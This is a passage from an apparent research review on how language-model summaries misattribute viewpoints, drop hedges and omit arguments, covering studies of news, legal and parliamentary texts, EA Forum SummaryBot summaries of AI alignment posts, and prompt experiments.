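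This error appeared in 40 of the 192 summaries (20.8%). It was most common near the beginning, because people often opened a conversation by explaining why they were asking, and the summary reported their explanation as fact.

Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion a subjective error and leave it out of their total for hallucinations. They think it is acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in cases such as a bank's conversation with a client. Leaving it out is reasonable for casual chats, where it hardly matters whether a summary says that a user is short of time or that the user said so. It is much less reasonable for a summary of a dispute, where readers mainly want to know who holds which view.

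At most 24% of the summaries attributed a statement to the wrong speaker. This is an upper bound because it counts every summary with an error of order, speaker or identity, though the annotators found no identity errors. Even a much lower rate would be worrying, because each conversation had only two participants, whose alternating turns were labelled "Human" and "Assistant", whereas a philosophy paper may discuss ten people's views without such labels.

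The 20.8% is still a poor estimate for other kinds of text. Most of the conversations were everyday requests, and many of the statements that the summaries restated as facts were ones nobody would dispute. The team also examined summaries from only one model, Llama 3.3, which is an older one.

### News questions put to AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly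 large effect.

The journalists found significant problems with the distinction between fact and opinion in 6% of the answers, with similar rates for the four assistants. Including less serious problems raises the share to 24%. The rate of significant problems ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Differences between languages may explain some of that spread, but some probably comes from journalists applying different standards.

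In one case, in an answer to Czech Radio, Copilot presented as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview in which a politician, Alexandr Vondra, gave this as his opinion. In another case, Copilot repeated the White House's account of how Donald Trump's tariffs worked without attributing it, although several economists had disputed that account.

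Chatbots also attributed opinions to the wrong source. ChatGPT attributed views on a minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly attributed them to Ukraine's economy minister. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" believed Orbán had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had only reported on the criticism.

Irony also caused errors. When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, the answer drew on a satirical column without identifying it as satire. It stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility.

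Sourcing problems were more common. The journalists found significant ones in 31% of the answers, such as a cited page that did not contain the claim or no link at all. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, such as altered or invented words.

The assistants had to find their own sources to answer the questions, so these rates don't show how often a model would make the same mistakes with a text the user supplied. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the EBU is campaigning for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. The journalists didn't know which assistant wrote each answer, which helps keep the comparison between assistants fair but doesn't remove any tendency to judge them all harshly.

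The assistants may have improved. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems of fact and opinion fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. The two rounds used different questions and, for some assistants, different product versions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Quoted objections

None of the studies covered here measures how often a summary reports a quoted objection as the author's own view. Hagar and colleagues and the EBU give examples of opinions presented as facts or attributed to someone else, and Ramnath and colleagues counted similar errors in chats, but none used a set of texts in which an author raises objections and answers them. The closest real case is probably Gemini's sentence about SVT, which presented someone who had reported a criticism as a critic.

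To measure the error, researchers would have to mark every objection, concession and supposition in a set of papers, record who holds each view, and check each summary sentence against those marks. They would also have to check whether the summary includes the author's reply. "Critics argue that output will fall" attributes the view correctly, but without the author's reply, it misleads readers about what the paper concludes.

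### How much of an argument a summary covers

A summary can attribute every statement correctly and still misrepresent a dispute by leaving out one side. When asked what China exports, Copilot used a Czech Radio article about a debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one of them.

Elaraby and Litman developed a way to measure such omissions. In Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, the starting point is a set of key arguments that people have marked in a document. A model splits each argument *r* into *n*(*r*) small facts. A model judge then counts how many of them, *k*(*r*), the summary states correctly. The score is the average share over all the key arguments, whose number is |*R*|:

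ARC = (1/|*R*|) × Σ *k*(*r*)/*n*(*r*)

Suppose a court judgment has one issue, one reason and one conclusion, each made up of four facts. A summary that includes all four facts from the conclusion, two from the reason and one from the issue scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Each argument counts equally, however many facts it contains.

The scores agreed moderately well with those of two legal experts who rated 87 summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.59, higher than for any of the older automatic measures that Elaraby and Litman tried.

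They used the method on summaries by eight small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They prompted the models only for a summary of a given length. The scores in this table come from a single judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

| | Legal opinions | Computer graphics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,049 | 40 |
| Share of the text with marked arguments | 8% | 74% |
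| Human summaries | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Best model | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Weakest model | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The best model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did about as well as the human summaries on the scientific papers and much worse on the legal opinions. One likely reason is that only a small part of a legal opinion contains the argument, so a model has to find a few important sentences among thousands of words. The comparison on legal opinions also favors the human summaries, because the key arguments seem to be defined as the ones those summaries contain, which would give them a nearly perfect score. The comparison on scientific papers is fairer because readers had rated the importance of each sentence separately.

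Omissions were far more common than errors. On the legal opinions, Qwen 2.5 7B left out 27.8% of the facts and misstated 3.2%. The models also covered conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them, even when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length. A reader could therefore easily miss why the court ruled as it did.

The models also drew mostly on the beginning and end of a document, and they tended to cover a legal opinion less well when its key arguments came later. In the scientific papers, they covered background claims, which describe earlier work or established knowledge, less well than the paper's own claims. Papers usually report other people's views in these background claims.

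The models are small and date from 2024, and the larger ones generally did better, so current models may well omit less. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) found in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* that using language models substantially improved on earlier systems for summarizing arguments.

ARC can't measure whether a summary treats the losing side fairly. The markings in the legal opinions cover the questions before the court, the reasons for its decision and its rulings, so a summary loses no points for omitting the arguments the court rejected.

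### Support and opposition as a graph

In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Greene and colleagues (2026) represent a European Parliament debate as a graph. Its points are the provisions of the resolution under discussion and the arguments from the speeches. Arrows show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument. They draw one graph from the transcript and another from the summary, then compare how well each provision fares in the two.

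Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, halfway between rejection (0) and acceptance (1), and every argument from a speech starts at 0.2. Supports raise the strength of whatever they point to, and attacks lower it. Suppose three arguments support a provision and one attacks it, and nothing supports or attacks the arguments themselves. The supports combine to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, and the attack counts for 0.2. The difference is 0.288, so the provision moves 28.8% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to a strength of 0.644. If a summary leaves out the attack, the strength rises to 0.744.

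The team applied this to summaries that Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku wrote of two debates. A summary kept the direction of a provision if it preserved net support, net opposition or an exact tie.

| Share of provisions | Sonnet, debate 1 | Haiku, debate 1 | Sonnet, debate 2 | Haiku, debate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction kept | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Strength within 0.1 of the original | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

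The results in the first row look alarming partly because the test is very strict. The paper lists the strengths of seven provisions in the original debate, and four of them were 0.50. A provision that nobody discussed also has a strength of 0.5, so a single general remark in the summary can move it above or below 0.5, which counts as a failure. In the first debate, Sonnet kept twice as many strengths within 0.1 as it kept directions, so many of its failures were small. Haiku's failures in the second debate were larger, and no provision stayed within 0.1 of its original strength.

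One provision called for the EU to continue its program of better regulation. In the transcript, it faced slight net opposition (a strength of 0.47). In Haiku's summary, it had overwhelming support (0.89), because three supporting arguments remained and only one attack. Sonnet's summary had five supporting arguments and six attacks, and the resulting strength of 0.54 is close to the original but counts as a change of direction.

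The graphs are unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew them by deciding whether each sentence supported, attacked or had no bearing on another. On 481 pairs that people had classified, it was right 68% of the time. The people agreed with each other on only 76.6% of the pairs, so no model could be expected to do much better. Some links look doubtful. One of the six "attacks" on the regulation program is a complaint that member states hesitate over long-term economic decisions, especially on energy, which has little to do with the program.

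Cunningham and colleagues also used the same graphs to calculate the share of relevant arguments that favored each provision, a simpler measure that is less sensitive to ties. In the first debate, the average was 0.53 for the transcript, 0.52 for Sonnet's summary and 0.58 for Haiku's. In the second, it was 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. Sonnet kept the overall balance, while Haiku tilted it towards support, most clearly in the second debate. These averages are a better guide than the 19–53% in the first row of the table, although two debates are too few to establish a general rate for either model.

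Standard measures of summary quality barely reflected the difference. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, gave all four summaries scores between 0.82 and 0.84.

### Speakers who disappear from the summary

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), a larger study of the same parliament, examined who gets left out of summaries. It used 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Each debate was summarized by Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

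The team measured how well a summary represented each speaker by asking another model, Qwen3, to extract everything the summary contained about that person's speech. They then compared this extract with the original speech. A summary scored low if it omitted the speaker or attributed the speech to someone else. Three experts checked a sample of 30 extracts and judged them correct 96% of the time.

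The team shows why this is necessary with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. A faithful summary had a BERTScore of 0.79. Swapping John's and Paul's opinions lowered the score only to 0.72, while fairly paraphrasing the summary lowered it to 0.62, so the ordinary score ranks a serious misattribution above a good paraphrase. When the team scored each speaker separately, the swap lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. That is only slightly below the paraphrase's 0.56, so a low score for a real speaker can mean either that the summary got the speech wrong or that it used different words.

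A speech's position in the debate had a large effect on how well the summaries represented it. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored those at the end and left out many in the middle. The paper calls GPT-5 an exception, but its statistical analysis shows that GPT-5 also put later speakers at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. This position effect matches what Elaraby and Litman found in legal opinions. In a debate, it means that speaking order can affect how well a speaker is represented more than the quality of the argument does.

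The Claude models' summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less well. This gap remained when the models read the parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. The summaries represented left-of-center parties somewhat better than others, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties' members said, rather than because they distorted what the others said.

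Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order, but breaking the task into steps did. In the most successful version, the model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then summarized all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and merged these summaries into one text.

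At least for Claude Sonnet 4, the method made the summaries more even partly by representing the speakers who had previously done best less fully or less accurately. According to the published coefficients, the predicted score of a speaker in the middle of a debate rose from about 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

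## Summaries of AI alignment writing

Nobody appears to have measured how often language models make these errors when summarizing long arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The evidence is individual summaries that anyone can compare with the originals. Most come from the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members write about AI, global health and animal welfare.

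### What a summary of an alignment argument can lose

In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) argues that AI developers and the rest of society are not treating alignment as seriously as the danger requires. The March 2026 EA Forum post contains a hedge, a scope condition and an argument that Dickens doesn't accept. The sentences in the last column of this table are invented.

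| | In the post | A summary that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Dickens doesn't "see how" the probability of extinction could be less than 25% | "The probability of extinction is at least 25%." |
| Scope condition | The figure applies "on the current trajectory" | "AI has at least a 25% chance of causing extinction, whatever people do." |
| Argument not accepted | Some people argue that the good developers have to be sloppy about safety, or worse ones will win the race | "Dickens argues that good developers have to be sloppy about safety." |

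Dickens understands the argument about the race but denies that it makes extinction unlikely. To show what someone could consistently believe, Dickens imagines a person who expects a 50% chance of death if Anthropic builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and 75% if xAI or Meta does. Dickens then adds that nobody they know of believes this. A model extracting the post's risk estimates could easily report these two numbers as Dickens's own.

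The full title, which adds that such worlds don't look like the real one, is also broader than the conclusion. Someone who read only the title might think that Dickens expects alignment to fail. In the post, Dickens allows that people may solve the problem, but predicts that they would do so by luck unless they start taking it much more seriously.

Some of the conditions on the 25% figure appear only in the comments, so even a faithful summary of the post would leave them out. When a reader asked what period the figure covered, Dickens replied that there was no exact time frame, but was assuming that superintelligence would arrive in the short to medium term. Dickens could see a good argument for a probability below 25% if superintelligence were 30 years away.

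The same reader asked about the chance of extinction in the ten years after superintelligence arrives. Dickens guessed 80% if developers build it with something like current techniques. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will build it that way, the guess contributes only 40 percentage points to their overall estimate. A summary that drops the condition doubles that contribution.

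Changing a single word can distort a summary as much as dropping a condition. Another commenter noted that "P(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, doesn't always mean extinction. According to the commenter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated in 2023 that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die from one, but he put extinction much lower. A summary that kept the 22% figure but replaced "takeover" with "extinction" would badly misreport the forecast, and a check for lost hedges wouldn't catch the mistake.

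### Automatic summaries on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's team runs SummaryBot, which posts summaries as comments on the original posts. Each summary has an opening sentence and a list of key points, and ends with an invitation to point out mistakes. This closing notice doesn't name the model that wrote the summary.

SummaryBot preserved the hedge and the scope condition in Dickens's post fairly well. The summary's opening sentence reported that it was "hard to see how" the risk could be below 25% without a dramatic shift in how people treat alignment. The summary omitted both the argument about the race and Dickens's answer to it, so it did not attribute the argument to the wrong person. Dickens wrote that success would come from luck unless people changed course, and the summary's first key point added a hedge by saying that it would "likely" come from luck.

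Attribution was less consistent. Two of the six key points stated Dickens's claims as facts, including the claim that pessimists get filtered out and leave "reckless optimists" in charge of AI companies. The summary also omitted Dickens's caveat that leading companies must employ some people who think catastrophe is more likely than not. Most readers will probably attribute the whole list to Dickens because the opening sentence begins with "The author argues", but anyone who copies a single point into their notes will lose those words.

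One reply called SummaryBot's summary a miss because of what it omitted. The post was already a list of short points, and the summary repeated some and ignored others. Dickens makes about 15 criticisms of AI developers and researchers, and the summary covers roughly six. It leaves out the criticisms that companies lobby against safety regulation and abandon safety commitments that become hard to meet.

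A bibliography site's abstract of Dickens's post limits the 25% figure to "the present trajectory", but it opens by stating as fact that current safety efforts lack the necessary rigor. It then presents this as evidence for a probability of at least 25%, whereas Dickens had only failed to see how the figure could be lower. It also changes Dickens's statement that AI capabilities get "more than 100 times" as much investment as safety to "approximately 100 times". Abstracts usually omit "the author argues" because the author's name appears above them, so the missing attribution will mislead people mainly when someone quotes the abstract elsewhere. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the abstract.

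Authors sometimes correct SummaryBot. In late 2025, one author gave its summary of their post on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) a B or B+ and pointed out two mistakes. One was a reference to "billions" of people using language models. The post estimated about one billion users and separately mentioned billions of prompts a day, so SummaryBot may have combined the two.

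The other mistake was in the structure of the argument. According to the summary, the author objected that AI systems learn from "static datasets". The author had actually assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems could keep learning from new data, and argued that they would still learn too slowly. The summary's version is weaker, because an opponent could answer it by building a system that learns continually.

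The summary contained a third discrepancy, which the author didn't mention. The post gave general intelligence less than a 0.1% chance of arriving before the end of 2032, but the summary had "before 2032", which shortens the forecast period by a year. The slip is understandable because one of the post's headings uses "by 2032". An author's corrections may therefore miss some of a summary's errors.

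Another author was more favorable about a summary of their post on whether AI that followed moral rules would be safe. The summary came from a script that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the author thought it represented the overall structure well but was "a little fuzzy" on some details.

These cases show that the errors occur, but not how often. Authors may be more likely to reply when a summary annoys or amuses them, and an author who doesn't reply may have found the summary accurate or may never have read it.

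### The LEAP survey, line by line

In the late 2025 post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the EA Forum user titotal criticized one question that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts. The post is about a survey on AI progress rather than alignment, but it also depends on a distinction between nearly identical claims.

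The institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. A footnote described the question differently, and the survey's actual question differed from both. To show why the differences matter, titotal worked out how one imagined expert would answer each version.

| Question | Where it appeared | Imagined expert's answer |
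|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote, as titotal understood it | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | About 37% |

The expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance but thinks the panel might misjudge it. The expert estimates a 90% chance that the panel will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is therefore 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

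For the survey's actual question, titotal supposed a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which makes the weighted average the best answer. This is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (The post gives 20 people and 35%, apparently because the calculation used 11 instead of 13.)

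Suppose an expert with the same view of the panel had answered 23%, or 13 people out of 57. This expert would expect that many to choose "rapid" even if progress were not rapid, and so would consider rapid progress almost impossible. The report's sentence would have presented the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The institute's researchers had made an error much like attribution loss, with no model involved. They had asked experts to forecast what panelists would say and reported the answer as a forecast about the world. After the criticism, they wrote instead that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

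SummaryBot's summary of the post compares with the original as follows.

| In the post | In the automatic summary |
|---|---|
| The main text, the footnote and the survey each had a different question | Kept, with all three described correctly |
| It is "pretty likely" that "a lot of people" answered the wrong question | The opening sentence states that the wording "caused respondents" to confuse the questions. A later point says they "likely" misinterpreted it |
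| The result needs an asterisk, because nobody can be sure how to interpret it | The statistic is "unsuitable as evidence" of what experts believe |
| The institute corrected the report and explained why it wants questions it can score | Kept |
| The institute said that the error had no large effect on its results, and titotal accepted this as a fair point | Kept as the institute's view, without titotal's agreement |
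| The criticism concerns one question out of 18 | "One" question, without the total |
| A direct question about progress should replace the old one, along with questions that the institute can score | Kept |
| One respondent admitted misreading the question | Missing |

The hardest part was keeping the three questions separate, and the summary did this even though the report had mixed them up. It also began each key point by attributing the claim to the author. It faithfully repeated the post's exaggerated claim that the three questions have different answers even under ideal reasoning. Two of the answers can be the same. With the 90% and 20% figures, an expert who gave rapid progress a two-thirds chance would also give a two-thirds chance that the panel would choose "rapid".

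The summary's most serious fault is in its opening sentence, the part people are most likely to read. The post has decent evidence that respondents misread the question. The wording ran to three and a half pages with no reminder at the end, and an experienced forecaster on the panel admitted making the mistake. This supports titotal's "pretty likely", but it doesn't establish that respondents in general confused the questions. The later "likely" in the summary corrects the certainty of the claim, but the summary still generalizes to "respondents" where the post has "a lot of people".

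The omission of the agreement between the two sides is harder to notice. The critic, titotal, wrote that the problem with this question did not invalidate the rest of the results, while insisting that the question was important. Although the summary attributes the institute's view correctly, it shows the institute defending its main findings against a critic, so readers will probably assume that the critic disputes them.

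Including the number 18 would also have helped, since the post's title refers to an error in "the LEAP survey". This omission is less important than the other two because the word "one" in the summary prevents the worst misunderstanding.

### Two digests of forum posts

A tool can damage a summary by cutting the source text before the model reads it. Around August 2023, the maker of one digest, who credited Siao as co-author, had GPT-4 summarize the week's most popular posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, another site with many posts on alignment. Some posts were too long for the model, so the maker cut text from the middle until they fit.

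Cutting the middle of an argument to shorten it is risky because the middle often contains the objections and the author's replies. A model given only the beginning and the end may summarize both correctly without indicating that anything is missing. Current models accept much longer texts, but the same problem can occur whenever a tool passes on only part of a document, as happened with the research agents that relied on search snippets.

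The maker thought the summaries were good enough to be useful, though they often dropped useful details or got the emphasis wrong. The maker had seen no outright fabrication but had spent little time checking, so this is weak evidence that there was none. One reader asked for a prominent disclaimer about the summaries' shortcomings.

Some entries have visible problems. The post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticized arguments for studying the inner workings of AI models. GPT-4 wrote that the author critiques "the Theory of Impact" of this research, turning many theories into one and dropping the "almost". But it kept the author's caution by writing that the research "may be overall harmful".

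The digest's entry for a video about three AI pioneers says that one of them, Yann LeCun, dismisses fears about AI "despite the growing consensus" among researchers that advanced AI could pose significant risks. Readers of the digest can't tell whether the claim of a consensus came from the video or from GPT-4.

Readers pointed out that the program that assembled the digest also left out co-authors and got some usernames wrong. These mistakes also led readers to credit work to the wrong people, though they did not come from GPT-4.

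People also make serious mistakes in forum digests. In August 2022, Zoe Williams summarized a book-length report on climate change and wrote that the report found climate change to be "one of the most important" long-term problems. The same sentence said that the report advised focusing mainly on other risks. A reader asked whether a "not" was missing. Williams reread the conclusion and changed the sentence to say that climate change was still important, but less so than some other global risks, such as biological ones.

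The reader could spot this error without opening the report because the two halves of the sentence were inconsistent. SummaryBot's opening sentence about the LEAP survey has no visible inconsistency that would prompt a similar question.

Zoe Williams also told readers where her summaries were less reliable. She left out technical AI posts because she lacked the background to summarize them well, and noted that she had skimmed one long article. She warned that her summaries of several researchers' views on using AI for alignment research were based on someone else's summaries. SummaryBot puts the same general notice under every summary, so readers can't tell from it which ones are less reliable.

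Her digest also includes a post whose conclusion is narrower than its title, *AGI Timelines are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant to Alignment*. She summarized the claim as applying only to decisions about training researchers and doing basic research, which would have time to be useful whether advanced AI was five years away or more than a hundred. Repeating only the title would wrongly suggest that timelines hardly matter for any decision about alignment.

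One human digest is not enough evidence that people summarize these arguments better than models do. Williams probably made other mistakes that no reader noticed, and some of SummaryBot's mistakes may also go unreported.

### What other fields can suggest

As with rewritten abstracts, a modest error rate per claim can leave at least one error in most summaries of a long argument. If a summary makes ten claims and the model has an independent 20% chance of strengthening each one, the chance that it strengthens at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

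This is an illustration, not an estimate for alignment writing. The 20% is close to the rates at which models changed the certainty of claims in research abstracts in spring 2026, but some of those changes were towards less certainty. The result also depends heavily on the chosen figure, and at 5% per claim, the share of summaries with at least one strengthened claim falls to about 40%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much, because they tend to cluster. A model may use a firm tone throughout one summary and a cautious one throughout another, or misreport several claims from the same difficult passage. The next table keeps the average at two strengthened claims per summary and changes only how the errors are distributed.

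| How the errors are distributed | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|
| Every claim has an independent 20% chance | 89% |
| Half the summaries have a 40% chance per claim, and the rest have none | 50% |
| A fifth of the summaries strengthen all ten claims, and the rest strengthen none | 20% |

The average error rate per claim is therefore not enough to work out how many summaries contain an error. The share of summaries with errors also doesn't measure how serious those errors are.

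Error rates measured on other kinds of text are also hard to apply to alignment writing. Peters and Chin-Yee mostly detected changes from the past tense to the present, but alignment arguments are largely in the present tense already, so their percentages are almost irrelevant here. The rates for single scientific findings are a little more relevant, because alignment authors hedge too, but those tests did not include objections that the author goes on to answer or long chains of conditions.

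Of the texts researchers have studied, legal opinions are probably the closest match to alignment writing, since they are long arguments whose conclusions depend on reasons given much earlier. Small models from 2024 left out far more of these arguments than they misstated. The two SummaryBot summaries examined here also omitted a good deal and misstated little, although the LEAP summary's misstatement was in its most prominent sentence.

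Summaries by the newest models could instead understate alignment arguments, because some recent GPT models add doubts when people ask them for careful revisions. SummaryBot, for example, added a "likely" in its summary of Dickens's post, though this small change doesn't show that the tool generally adds caution.

A proper study would not be hard to set up, because SummaryBot's summaries are public and appear below the posts. Researchers could draw a random sample of alignment posts and mark the hedges, conditions and rejected arguments in each before reading its summary. They would also need to find out which model wrote each summary, since the tool's model may have changed over time.

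## Experiments with prompts, settings and choice of model

Researchers have tested whether rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or switching models makes summaries more faithful. Asking the model to be accurate often made the summaries' claims broader.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tested three prompts. The plain prompt was only a request for a summary. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

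Six models used each of the three prompts to summarize the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries had a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
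| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| All six (of 600) | 315 | 345 | 386 |

In the regression, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). In the table, the share of generalized summaries rose from 53% to 64%.

The effect of the accuracy prompt differed greatly between models. DeepSeek broadened 29 of the 80 restricted abstracts with the plain prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved, broadening 8 abstracts instead of 14. With so few abstracts, that improvement could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's increase is far too large to be explained that way.

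The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall (p = 0.59), but with it LLaMA 3.3 produced 13 fewer generalized summaries and DeepSeek produced 22 more.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired through something like "ironic rebound", in which people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. They did not test this, and they warn against treating models too much like people. A test could compare "do not introduce inaccuracies" with a positive version such as "be accurate". If rebound were the cause, only the negative wording should backfire.

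Simpler explanations are possible. The prompt didn't define "inaccuracy", so a model could treat "reduces" as an accurate version of "reduced". The prompt may also have led some models to write longer summaries, with more chances to state a result in the present tense. Nobody has tested these explanations either.

A request for accuracy can also make a model more cautious than its source. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-Astra to make paragraphs scientifically accurate, it added doubts that were not in the original text.

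### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added more specific instructions to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. They first told the models to preserve the meaning of the text, then also told them not to hallucinate, and finally added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." They averaged the results across their five main models.

| | Paraphrase | News version |
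|---|---|---|
| Certainty changed, original prompt | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Certainty changed, all three instructions | 40.1% | 41.9% |

The reprimand about hallucination did not backfire here, although it was also a negative instruction. This is some evidence against ironic rebound as a general explanation, but the models and the measure were different.

The instructions about meaning and hallucination made increases and decreases in certainty less common by similar proportions, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced the two. With the original paraphrase prompt, 26.7% of the findings gained certainty and 23.9% lost it. With all three instructions, 19.4% gained certainty and 20.7% lost it.

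A summary can be unbiased on average and still contain errors. Suppose it makes ten claims, and the model strengthens two, weakens two by the same amount and leaves six alone. The average change is zero, but four claims are wrong. Someone who acts on an overstated claim about a drug gets no help from an understated claim about its side effects. Average bias is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader can trust any one sentence.

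The remaining 40% probably overstates how often the prompt failed, because it includes slight changes in wording and probably a few false positives by the judge. The basic paraphrase prompt also told the models not to copy phrases from the source, so the instruction being tested might work better in a prompt that lets them copy "may" or "suggests".

The team added the instructions one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what the certainty instruction would do alone. Belem and colleagues propose giving the model worked examples, or having a second model reject rewrites that change the certainty, but they tested neither.

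### Naming the errors to avoid

Singha Roy and colleagues wrote a prompt that described particular errors. They told models to state the conditions under which a result was shown and not to generalize beyond them. They also told models to report disagreements between sources, not to combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and to avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warranted it.

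When the models worked from their usual web searches, these instructions reduced the share of materially distorted conclusions in research reports from 29% to 26% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models also had the full text of the documents, the shares fell to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions probably work well only with the full text, because a model can't report a condition that is missing from the text it has.

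One report answered a question about how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The original version recommended that protection for existing knowledge be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of the cited studies had succeeded with frozen components. When given the documents and the instructions, the model included frozen components among the options, and its conclusion was still useful.

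The reports written with both were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only about 10% fewer conclusions, so the improvement in scores did not come simply from drawing fewer conclusions. The task was to answer a question from many sources, so the effect may differ for a summary of one paper.

Specific instructions also helped models check legal citations, which is a different task from summarizing. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models judged whether a cited passage supported a claim. A revised prompt told them to check that any quoted words appeared in the passage and not to accept a passage just because it was on the right topic. On the harder examples, recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) rose by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of documents. The revised prompt also included an example of a wrong citation,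 which may explain part of the gain.

The results are consistent with the idea that specific instructions work and general requests for accuracy don't, but no experiment described here compared the two on the same summaries.

### Claim lists, quotations and the past tense

Another approach is to make the model do some work before it writes the summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested this with five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters compared the models' summaries of 120 texts, including research papers, news, EU laws and Chinese novels, with summaries written by people.

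The table shows how often the human summary beat the models' summaries on faithfulness. A lower figure is better for the models, and 50% would mean a tie.

| Prompt | Human summary more faithful |
|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a summary | 74% |
| Detailed instructions for the type of text | 68% |
| Detailed, after listing the main claims and their evidence | 65% |
| Detailed, then correcting a draft against the source | 64% |

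The detailed prompts for four of the five types of text told the models not to add information from outside the source. Unlike the accuracy prompt in the 2025 study, this did not make the summaries less faithful, but the detailed prompts also contained much else. Listing claims and correcting a draft each helped a little more, but differences of three or four points on 120 texts could easily be due to chance. The raters judged overall faithfulness, so a lost hedge may have had little effect on their scores.

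Older evidence is less favorable to this kind of preparation. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-4.1 summarized texts from eight collections. Its average score on one automatic measure of faithfulness was 72 with a plain prompt and 61 when it had to reason before writing. On another measure of faithfulness, the scores were 34 and 33.

Quoting the source might preserve qualifiers better than paraphrasing it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a study of how AI systems remember long conversations, gives the example of a user who said "use type hints everywhere", referring to a kind of label in program code. A summary recorded that the user liked type hints but left out "everywhere", while a system that stored the user's exact words kept it. This is only one example, and an easy one, because the whole request was in a single sentence. In a research paper,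 the claim may be in one sentence and its main condition in the next, so quoting only the claim would leave out the condition.

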